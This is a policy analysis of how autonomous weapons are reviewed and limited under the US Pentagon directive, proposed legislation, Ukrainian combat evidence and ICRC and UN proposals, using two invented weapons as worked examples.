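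The gun would lose the exemption and need a senior review if the commander also wanted it to fire at infantry cutting through the fence, because people are not materiel. It would also need review if its operator could not in practice stop an attack in time. If twenty drones arrived together, the operator might be able to shut the gun down when a helicopter appeared, but would probably not notice that one of the drones was friendly.

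Whether the gun qualifies for the exemption depends partly on trials with real operators at the console. But if the service treats the gun as exempt from the start, no senior official has to review those trials.

The vehicle hunter needs both reviews because it attacks on its own, nobody can supervise it once jamming has cut the link, and it is not defending anything. The brigade would have only a weak argument that its operators had selected a specific group of targets, the tanks that the reconnaissance drone saw twenty minutes earlier. The munition searches 100 square kilometres for up to an hour and will attack any tank it finds.

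The directive also poses a more practical difficulty because it classifies weapons by intended use. A service could buy a munition for use only against targets that an operator has selected, and skip the senior review, even though the software can select and attack targets by itself. Commanders would then need further approval before using it as an autonomous weapon. In principle this rule closes the gap, but in combat, with the link jammed and tanks approaching, it depends on a commander choosing not to use a function the weapon already has.

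If the munition did go to review, the requirement on risk to non-targets would probably be the hardest to meet. Officials would have to be satisfied that the munition's design and planned use took account of the bus, the ambulance and the surrendering crew. The monitoring requirement would be almost as hard, since the munition's owners might never learn what it had hit. Careful reviewers could refuse approval, limit it to a smaller and emptier area, or require a second drone to film the results, while hurried reviewers could accept the plan unchanged. Either group could claim to have followed the directive, because it leaves so much to their judgement.

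### "Appropriate" and "sufficient"

Critics complain most often about this looseness. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. If nobody can say which level would be inappropriate, reviewers have little basis for rejecting a weapon, and outsiders little basis for objecting to an approval.

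Defenders reply that the vagueness is deliberate. A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and every kind of warfare. The invented weapons support this. If every attack required human approval, the base gun would be nearly useless against twenty drones at once, the situation it is meant for. A service could field the vehicle hunter, if supervision were always enough, by promising that an operator would watch it while the link lasted.

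Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS for its June 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he and his colleagues wrote it to be adaptable to new technologies. He also trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Soldiers have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, especially where a failure would hurt them or their mission. Those reasons are weaker where a failure would hurt others, since a weapon that hunts vehicles and sometimes hits a tractor 10 kilometres away is still useful to the brigade that launched it.

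The need for flexibility is a good reason not to impose a single rule on all weapons. It is a weaker reason for the directive to have no numerical standard, since reviewers could set different numbers for each weapon. For the base gun, they might accept the loss of one friendly drone for every 200 attackers it shoots down, but allow no shots into the helicopter's corridor. They could set quite different figures for the vehicle hunter. If they wrote the figures down, an inspector could check a year later whether the weapon had met them.

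The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it does not set any of those thresholds. It also requires a standard of testing that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could kill dozens of people should face harder tests than one that could only destroy a drone. The principle is sensible, but reviewers must decide how much harder the tests should be.

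A programme that must show 98 correct identifications in 100 has an incentive to choose easy scenes for the test. This is a reason to specify the test conditions along with the required score. The directive makes a start by requiring realistic conditions and an adaptive enemy.

### What outsiders can find out

A flexible standard would worry people less if they could see how officials apply it, but almost none of the record is public. In 2019, seven years after the directive created the senior review, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed it. Critics often cite this statement, but it doesn't show whether nobody was trying to build the kind of weapon that needs the review, or whether the exemptions were wide enough, or the services' classifications generous enough, for every weapon to avoid it.

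The Pentagon has since disclosed little about these reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who would not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of March 2026, senior defence officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. A few months later a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV carried, that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". This weakly suggests that no AI weapon with that authority was in use.

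Recent defence acts require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, to notify Congress of any waiver, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary can therefore no longer grant a waiver without lawmakers finding out, which answers part of the complaint about waivers. The public still can't tell whether any weapon has passed the senior review, failed it or received a waiver.

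The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published review of the vehicle hunter might reveal to an enemy which camouflage net defeats its camera. But the number of weapons that officials reviewed, rejected or exempted each year would show whether the review ever stops a weapon, without revealing such weaknesses.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The policy may be about to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive and required a review of it every year after that. CSIS researchers Bondar and Mande note that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published when the 2023 version came out, describes officials who expected AI to play a growing role in weapons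 and accepted that policy would have to change in response.

The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a version newer than the 2023 text. A revision might exist without an announcement, because the duty to notify the defence committees does not require the Pentagon to publish anything. The military's revised targeting doctrine became known only when Bloomberg reported on it, about two months after its approval.

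The memorandum gives conflicting indications of what a new directive would contain. It calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and criticizes the bureaucracy of earlier administrations. It also calls for rigorous testing and requires that all AI the national security agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines these terms strictly. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed.

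Once jamming cuts the vehicle hunter's link, nobody can monitor or correct it, so on a plain reading of the definition it is not controllable. If the new directive applied that definition literally, it would prohibit weapons that hunt beyond the reach of a radio link, which the 2023 version allows after review. Such a prohibition would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. A drafter who wanted to permit these weapons would probably count the limits set before launch as a form of control.

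The memorandum could also strengthen retesting. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a manufacturer wanted to give the vehicle hunter a new recognition model between launches, officials would at least know that there was a change to retest.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worries that the Pentagon will revise the directive too quickly. According to his office, he warned Hegseth in a letter about shorter testing, weaker safeguards and less room for human judgement. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also pointed out that an accident could lead a host country to restrict US bases or overflights. An adversary who understood a hastily fielded system might therefore cause such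 an accident on purpose. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June, but had not heard from Hegseth's office when NOTUS published its article that month.

### The Senate committee's bill

Congress could make the review process more secure by writing it into law instead of leaving it to an internal directive. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 that would do this and specify criteria for verification, validation and testing. According to the Arms Control Association, these provisions mostly follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

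The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it somewhat more specific. Weapons would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack, with a fail-safe for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The base gun could easily meet these requirements. The vehicle hunter could meet them only if lawmakers accepted supervision that lasts until the enemy starts jamming. Its records would also be destroyed with it unless it transmitted them first.

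The draft would also create an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may be its most useful provision. If a gun at one base nearly fires on a helicopter, every other base with the same software needs to know. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a shared record would give reviewers evidence before anyone died. The repository would work only if units reported their own mistakes, and they are less likely to do that if they could lose the weapon as a result.

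A separate clause would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

In June the committee's bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, NOTUS reported, and its drafters had still not explained what human judgement would involve in practice. The two chambers usually agree on the final text of the defence act only near the end of the year, and they can weaken or drop any of these provisions before then.

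### Testers and staff

Both the directive and the Senate draft rely on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for operational testing, approves test plans for major programmes and decides how much retesting a change requires. The Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as expected against adaptive adversaries.

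The office is shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, saying that some of its work was redundant and not required by law. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The services would continue testing with their own testers, but fewer outsiders would check the results of a service that wants a weapon, and frequent software updates would add to the work of those who remained.

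The Pentagon's office for AI policy has similar trouble. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes 64 lines of effort that the department set out in 2022 to put its ethical principles into practice. By April 2026, 29 of them were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The directive requires the senior officials to verify, among other things, that AI weapons are consistent with that 2022 plan, which the department has not finished carrying out.

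The division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. A council for sharing problems and solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period. In August 2025, the Pentagon also had its chief AI office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The under secretary's job is to advance new technology, but the directive also requires the under secretary to sign off on weapons before development. The AI office may now find it harder to raise objections that its new superior does not want to hear.

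GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of them weapons and others tools for tasks such as surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

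The six are not necessarily bad news, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The three are more troubling, because any weapon that goes through senior review must have a monitoring regime before it is fielded. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, so a review of ten projects cannot show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, though most had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules.

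The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and meeting schedule and to deal with the staff shortage. As of 22 October it had carried out neither, and officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts.

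## The case for letting combat results and the cost of delay decide

People can die while they wait for a weapon to be reviewed. If the base gun could have stopped an attack in March but officials approve it only in June, the March deaths are partly a result of the review. Such deaths are easy to overlook because nobody holds a hearing about deaths that happen before a gun arrives, whereas a gun that shoots down a medical helicopter may end someone's career. Some officials therefore want the threshold to include the risk of waiting and want field results to count as evidence.

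### What waiting costs

Some attacks arrive too fast for a person to approve each response. If twenty drones come within range of the base's gun at once, an operator who takes five seconds to check each picture can approve fire on six, and the other fourteen get through.

Jamming can make it impossible to ask a person for approval even when there is plenty of time. *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes electronic warfare as one of the main reasons for developing autonomous systems. A pilot may fly a drone for ten minutes, find an ammunition truck, and lose the video feed a few hundred metres away. Unless the drone can continue without the pilot, the crew has wasted it and the truck delivers its load.

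Delay in approving a weapon can also lead to deaths. Suppose drones kill two people a month at a base without the gun. With the gun as it is now, drones would kill 0.5 a month on average, and the gun's own mistakes would kill another 0.1. Six more months of testing would halve those mistakes. Over those six months, 12 people would die if the base waited for the tests, compared with 3.6 if it used the gun in the meantime. The testers can keep working while the gun is in use, so the base would get the improved version on the same day either way. Waiting would save lives only if the gun's mistakes were more than fifteen times as deadly as assumed.

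The estimate of 0.1 is the weak point, because anyone would need testing to know it. The calculation also counts everyone together, although soldiers on the base get the protection while the helicopter's patients and the families beyond the fence bear much of the new risk. Still, a reviewer who ignores the 12 deaths is also making a judgement about risk.

### Counting delay as a risk

The Pentagon adopted much of this reasoning in January 2026. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means roughly how well an AI system does what its users intend. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and it creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set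 by statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is policy rather than law, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. But the strategy covers all military AI, including office software, and does not mention the directive.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to the official release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer published as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. Lawyers should generally finish a weapon's review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the unit that made it notifies Hegseth's office.

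If another service or federal agency has already cleared a configuration, a use or a test result, officials must also use its documents to speed up their own decision, ExecutiveGov reports. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that JIATF-401, a counter-drone task force, will keep the shared technical data and hazard assessments. The task force adopted standard testing guidelines in March, which should make results from different places easier to compare.

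Suppose a desert base has already tested the base gun. Officials elsewhere could rely on those tests to approve the gun for six months while their own testers finish trials with friendly drones. This makes sense for the gun's ammunition and its basic ability to hit a small drone. But if the desert base had no helicopter corridor and no houses beyond its fence, officials can learn little from its tests about the worst things the gun could do at the new site. How far they can rely on the tests depends largely on whether they count the helicopter and the houses as a new use or a material change.

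The memorandum makes it harder to refuse a request than to approve one. An official who denies a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, but the official release mentions no such duty for approvals. An official with doubts but no proof will be tempted to approve. Supporters would say this corrects an older bias, because officials could previously delay a request without explaining why.

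Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November. The changes are small, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The new text removes a deputy general counsel who was to help with legal work on unmanned systems, and a line about that lawyer's role in fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now reach the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser. The paperwork therefore passes through a task force whose job includes speeding things up, but lawyers still have to do the reviews.

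The memorandum does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons, including those under the federal statute on protecting certain sites from drones. According to the official release, the memorandum also does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. A base may therefore receive its gun months sooner, but with no new permission to let it fire without approval.

### Combat as the test

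Hegseth wants the same speed in buying drones and robots of all kinds. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, and a preparatory effort called Project Agincourt. Realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will test autonomous systems and show which ones to expand quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In an October open letter reported by MeriTalk, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, also wrote that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that systems that do badly will be cut.

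West and Strasiser also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". But *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that their plan measures success by how fast troops with a problem get a solution they can use on the battlefield. A team judged by this measure has little reason to spend another month looking for rare mistakes.

Good combat results could justify buying ten thousand more drones that people aim, but letting those drones fire without approval is a separate decision. Someone will probably cite the same results when proposing to drop the approval step, and the organisation that wants the weapon may have produced them. National Law Review's guide to the new bodies lists a single joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command, which would also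 have authority over operational tests. The Pentagon's independent test office exists to avoid this kind of arrangement.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that West and Strasiser set a target of initial operations by 1 October 2027 in a memo of 30 November. They also wrote in the memo that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress passed no legislation.

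The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further, at least as a forecast. Its new chapter on the future says that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine predicts a shift to AI starting actions while humans monitor it. If the action is an attack, human supervision would replace human approval. But an "action" could also be something smaller, such as sending a drone for a second look.

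The chapter does not give firing authority to any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

The Pentagon official assured Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That is compatible with this forecast if the official was describing only the present. The official must also have been excluding Phalanx and Aegis, presumably because their older software did not count as AI.

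### What Ukraine's hit rates measure

Ukraine provides the best evidence that autonomy can help an army in war. Michael Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* lists greater autonomy to counter jamming among the innovations that have reversed recent Russian gains. Defense One (2026) goes further and calls Ukraine's focus on AI and robotics the core reason that several long-term trends have turned in its favour.

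The most widely quoted figures come from a March 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She wrote that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful engagements from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent (Breaking Defense, 2025). She also wrote that crews could often achieve their aim with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a drone that hits one time in nine needs nine attempts on average, and one that hits three times in four needs about 1.3. But they may come from the same experience, in which case the second does not confirm the first.

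The software in these drones flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. CSIS noted that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. The higher success rate is therefore mostly evidence of how well the software steers a drone to its target. If a pilot marks a truck and the drone keeps tracking it after the video feed cuts out, the drone works much like a homing missile. The pilot decided that the truck was not an ambulance, so the hit rate doesn't measure how well the software would have made that decision.

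This was still the usual arrangement in August 2026. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described it in a Business Insider interview carried by Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. Many Ukrainian drones use what he calls target lock, which lets them continue after operators lose control. He said target lock was quite useful, partly because operators often lose the signal before impact even without jamming. Steep dives, for example, can break the satellite link of the Hornet, a medium-range strike drone.

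Some Ukrainian weapons have probably used AI for more than guidance. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in lorries to places near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to follow their planned route, and had warheads that would activate automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the airfields and the kind of target, much as Russian operators apparently chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. UNN also quotes an assessment that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian supplies that Ukrainian drone units publicise. These accounts don't include a separate success rate for target selection.

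Other numbers need similar care. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold this year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. This shows that crews want the technology, but not how accurate it is. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* attributes the Hornet's success rate of "above 80%" to a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. Russian observers can see the Hornets that arrive but may miss many that crash on the way, which would inflate the rate.

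The ministry's trials come closer to testing target selection. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. A drone that passes can find and track a vehicle. The organisers would have to put other vehicles, such as a bus and an ambulance, on the same road to learn whether it would also attack the wrong one.

### What a hit rate leaves out

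A hit rate measures how often a weapon reaches its target, whatever the target is. Suppose a crew launches 100 manually flown drones and 15 hit, including one that strikes a civilian car the pilot mistook for a military one. Better guidance could then raise the hit rate to 75 per cent while also raising the number of civilian cars struck by mistake to five.

Defenders of the drones can fairly reply that one in fifteen hits was wrongful in both cases, so a crew that needs only 15 hits can now launch 20 drones and still expect one mistake. They can also point out that the 85 drones that missed in the first case came down somewhere with their explosives. Better guidance can therefore protect bystanders when a person has chosen the target well, but it can't correct a bad choice and makes one more likely to kill.

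The same problem can affect defence. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that in February 2026 US border officers at Fort Bliss, in Texas, used a military laser to shoot down metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartel drones. Judged by hits alone, the laser did well. The error came to light because someone identified the objects. It also shows that human operators misidentify targets even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

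In combat, what a weapon hit may never be identified, and the vehicle hunter sends back no picture of it. Suppose a brigade launches 100 of these munitions, all of which hit something, and a second drone films the results of 60. If 57 of the 60 hit tanks, the brigade may report 95 per cent correct. The true figure could be from 57 to 97 per cent, depending on what the other 40 hit. The filmed attacks will tend to be those in clear weather and light jamming, so the other 40 may well include a higher share of wrong targets.

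Using combat results as evidence also requires a military that is willing to count its mistakes. The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute in New York, writes that the Pentagon has sharply reduced both its weapons testing and its efforts to assess the risk of civilian harm. If commanders rely on combat for evidence while cutting the staff who investigate civilian deaths, the record will mostly contain successes.

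In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (2026), Küsters and Conradie find no evidence that AI targeting has reduced civilian casualties, although its supporters often say that greater precision spares civilians. They argue that precision is worth little if the speed and number of attacks leave nobody time to catch errors. Their evidence comes largely from Gaza and Iran, where software proposed targets and people approved them. It is therefore a reason for caution about fast targeting in general, but doesn't show that autonomous weapons would do worse than the people who approved those strikes.

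Good results may also fail to carry over to another war, or to the next month of the same one. West and Strasiser themselves expect commanders in Europe and the Pacific to need different mixes of systems. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports Hegseth as saying that Ukraine's lesson is the ability to adapt and "not that one type of drone wins wars". If he is right, last year's hit rate partly reflects how quickly Ukrainian engineers could change the drone. The same drone might soon rarely hit its targets if an army updated its software only twice a year. Commanders can also learn little about how a weapon would behave near a populated town from its results on a front line that most civilians have left.

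### Test ranges have gaps too

Peacetime tests share many of these weaknesses. A range has few civilians, the opposing force follows safety rules, and the results come from one climate. During a US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, drone batteries struggled in temperatures of up to 50.5 degrees. Brigadier Karen Peek of the British Army said that an opposing force free to act as it chose made the exercise harder than a scripted simulation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. But no exercise can reproduce an enemy who is trying to kill people and has had two years to study the weapon. An army that refused to learn from combat would lose the most realistic evidence it could get.

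The main advantage of a test range is that testers know what each target is. If they place an ambulance there, they can count how often the weapon attacks it. They can also repeat a scene with and without jamming, and a failure need not hurt anyone. Combat is realistic, but testers have no reliable record of what each target was, and the people harmed by a failed trial never agreed to take part.

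Armies could keep human approval and still learn more from combat about how well software selects targets. Software on a drone that a pilot controls could record which object it would have chosen, and analysts could compare its choices with the pilot's. After a few thousand flights under real jamming and against a real enemy, they would know how often the two disagreed and, where other footage existed, which was right. The evidence would not cover flights that lost their link early and never returned their records, and those flights matter most to the case for autonomy.

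### Does speed justify attacks as well as defence?

The argument from speed is strong for the base gun because the attacking drones will arrive within a minute, whether or not anyone is ready. Their course towards the base is also a clue to what they are. There is usually no such deadline for a tank in a field 5 kilometres from the nearest soldier.

Supporters reply that attacks can be urgent too. Under the revised doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and an army that always fires second may lose. Some targets also disappear quickly. Suppose a rocket launcher needs four minutes to fire on a town and drive away. A person with a working link to the munition can look at the picture and approve an attack in 20 seconds, so speed alone does not require the munition to fire without approval. But nobody can approve the attack if the enemy jams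 the link, however long the launcher stays. For most attacks, the case for autonomy therefore depends more on jamming than on speed.

Armies have other ways to deal with jamming. The pilot can choose the target before the link fails, as Ukrainian crews do. Russia attached long fibre-optic cables to its drones, which jammers cannot block. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, told Euromaidan Press that this was far more effective than AI. Neither method would be much of a substitute for autonomy in the vehicle hunter. It looks for tanks that nobody has found yet, so a pilot could not choose the target beforehand, and a cable would probably snag or break during an hour of circling over 100 square kilometres.

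That gives the brigade a reason to accept more risk, but it does not make the munition better at recognising an ambulance. How much risk is reasonable depends on what happens if the brigade waits. When a rocket launcher is firing on a town, people may die every minute, so the brigade is in nearly the same position as the crew of the base gun. A supply truck or a tank under a tree is also a military target, but losing sight of it for a day usually does little harm.

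## The case for limits on target, place and time

Even if the base gun and the vehicle-hunting munition had equally accurate recognition software, it would be reasonable to give the gun more authority, because it fires at small aircraft close to a base, while the munition searches 100 square kilometres of countryside that also contains a bus. Many governments and humanitarian organisations therefore first consider what a weapon may attack and where, and only then how well it performs.

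Armies have mostly limited autonomous weapons in these ways already. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that some have existed for years, but with limits on their targets, duration, area and surroundings. In an earlier statement to the UN talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that these weapons are generally used defensively, against objects, in places with few civilians, and that a person can still switch them off. The Harpy, which can hunt radars for nine hours without supervision, is an exception.

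### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC helps people caught up in wars and promotes international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight. It wants governments to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

The first prohibition covers unpredictable weapons, which a position paper from the ICRC (2026) describes as those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a commander cannot direct an attack at a military target without knowing roughly what the weapon will do. Nobody can tell whether a weapon is predictable without testing it, so evidence about performance matters from the start even on this view.

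The second prohibition covers weapons aimed at people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any whose target profile (the pattern of sensor data the weapon looks for) represents a person. The first part closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines.

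The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets, and their status can change in a second without a change of uniform. The ICRC also worries that armed groups or criminals would get hold of these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort. The moral objection to letting machines kill people, discussed in the next section, is another argument against these weapons.

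For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes a combination of limits. It would restrict targets to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars, which remain military whatever they are doing. The working paper contrasts them with a civilian bus, which may temporarily carry troops. Software can learn to recognise a bus, but it can't tell from the bus's appearance whether it is carrying troops or civilians.

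Limits on duration, area and scale help a person to exercise judgement over a specific attack. A commander approves an attack based on what reconnaissance shows at the time, and that information goes out of date. Nobody can check 100 square kilometres as carefully as 4. Scale includes the number of attacks. Capping that number limits the harm a fault can do before anyone notices, which is especially useful for weapons that share software.

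The ICRC also suggests confining these weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, so that a recognition error would not kill a bystander. It wants effective human supervision, with enough time to intervene and switch the weapon off, which could catch mistakes that the other limits miss. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* presents some of the strictest limits, including the complete absence of civilians, as examples, so governments could adopt the general approach but set looser limits.

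### The two invented weapons under these limits

| Limit | Base gun | Vehicle hunter |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on people | Met, if it fires only at uncrewed aircraft | Met on paper, but tanks have crews |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Attack drones qualify; a hobbyist's drone does not | Tanks qualify; the bus, tractors and ambulance do not |
| Area, duration and scale | The last 1.5 kilometres, during an alert | 100 square kilometres, one hour, one attack |
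| No civilians present | Partly met: a helicopter sometimes passes and there are houses nearby | Not met |
| Supervision | An operator can stop it | None once jamming cuts the link |

The base gun fits the proposal fairly well. Its owners could remove much of the remaining danger by preventing it from firing into the helicopter's corridor or towards the houses, although some drones would then get through from those directions.

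The vehicle-hunting munition has more serious problems, one of which reveals a gap in the ICRC's position. One of the ICRC's main reasons for banning attacks on people is that they might surrender. But a tank is an object, so the munition could comply with that ban and still kill a crew who were climbing out with their hands up. Restricting targets to tanks makes the munition less likely to destroy a civilian vehicle, but it doesn't protect a tank crew trying to surrender.

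The brigade could also shrink the square to 2 kilometres by 2, move it well away from the town and allow ten minutes. But a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour would have covered 10 kilometres in the twenty minutes since the reconnaissance drone saw it, so the small square would probably be empty by the time the munition arrived. To use a tight limit, the brigade would need a much fresher sighting, and if it had a drone watching the tanks live, it might not need an autonomous munition.

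### Why a narrow task needs less evidence

Limits on target, place and time can replace some of the evidence otherwise needed to let a weapon fire without human approval, mainly because they give it fewer chances to make a serious mistake.

Suppose the brigade's superiors will accept a 1 per cent chance that a launch ends in an attack on a civilian vehicle. If the munition examines forty civilian vehicles during its hour over the large square, it must mistake no more than about one in 4,000 for a tank. If it examines just one civilian vehicle over a small, remote square, an error rate of one in 100 is enough. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the munition doesn't find a real tank first. The number of trials testers need is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate they have to rule out, so they need about forty times as many for the large square.

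A narrow task also has fewer combinations of conditions to test. Testers might want to try the munition on six kinds of vehicle, in four kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain, with and without jamming. That makes 144 combinations, or 7,200 trials at fifty per combination. If the munition may fly only in clear weather over open farmland, there are 12 combinations and 600 trials. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that as the range of conditions widens, designers and operators find it harder to say in advance where a system is reliable.

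These reductions in testing depend on other evidence. Somebody has to show, with recent video or good local knowledge, that the remote square is nearly empty, and also that the munition stays inside it. This is usually easier than showing that a camera can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier in the rain. Testers can check in an afternoon that the base gun stops firing at 1.5 kilometres, though checking every mode would take longer.

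### Two tiers in Geneva

Most supporters of a treaty favour a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC's proposal is one version. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to spend a year negotiating a two-tier protocol under the conventional weapons treaty.

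Governments disagree about what to prohibit. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, would prohibit weapons that armies could not use in compliance with humanitarian law, or whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as that law requires. These prohibitions would mostly confirm existing law, since armies already may not lawfully use such weapons. The ICRC wanted the ban on attacking people partly so that the text would go further.

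Limits on how weapons operate have been less contentious. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The December draft added a limit on the number of attacks, a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, for instance by learning during the mission, and that it could be switched off or would disable itself. But by August the ICRC was complaining that the restriction to objects that are military by nature had been dropped.

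On 4 September the group adopted its final report, which describes an autonomous weapon by its capability to identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The chair said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter. The Altius drone would therefore probably count as autonomous even if an operator approves every attack. Promising to use a weapon only on targets that a person had selected would not exempt it from the definition either, though it might exempt it from the Pentagon's senior review. The text does allow for a "specific group of targets", which the chair described as a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation.

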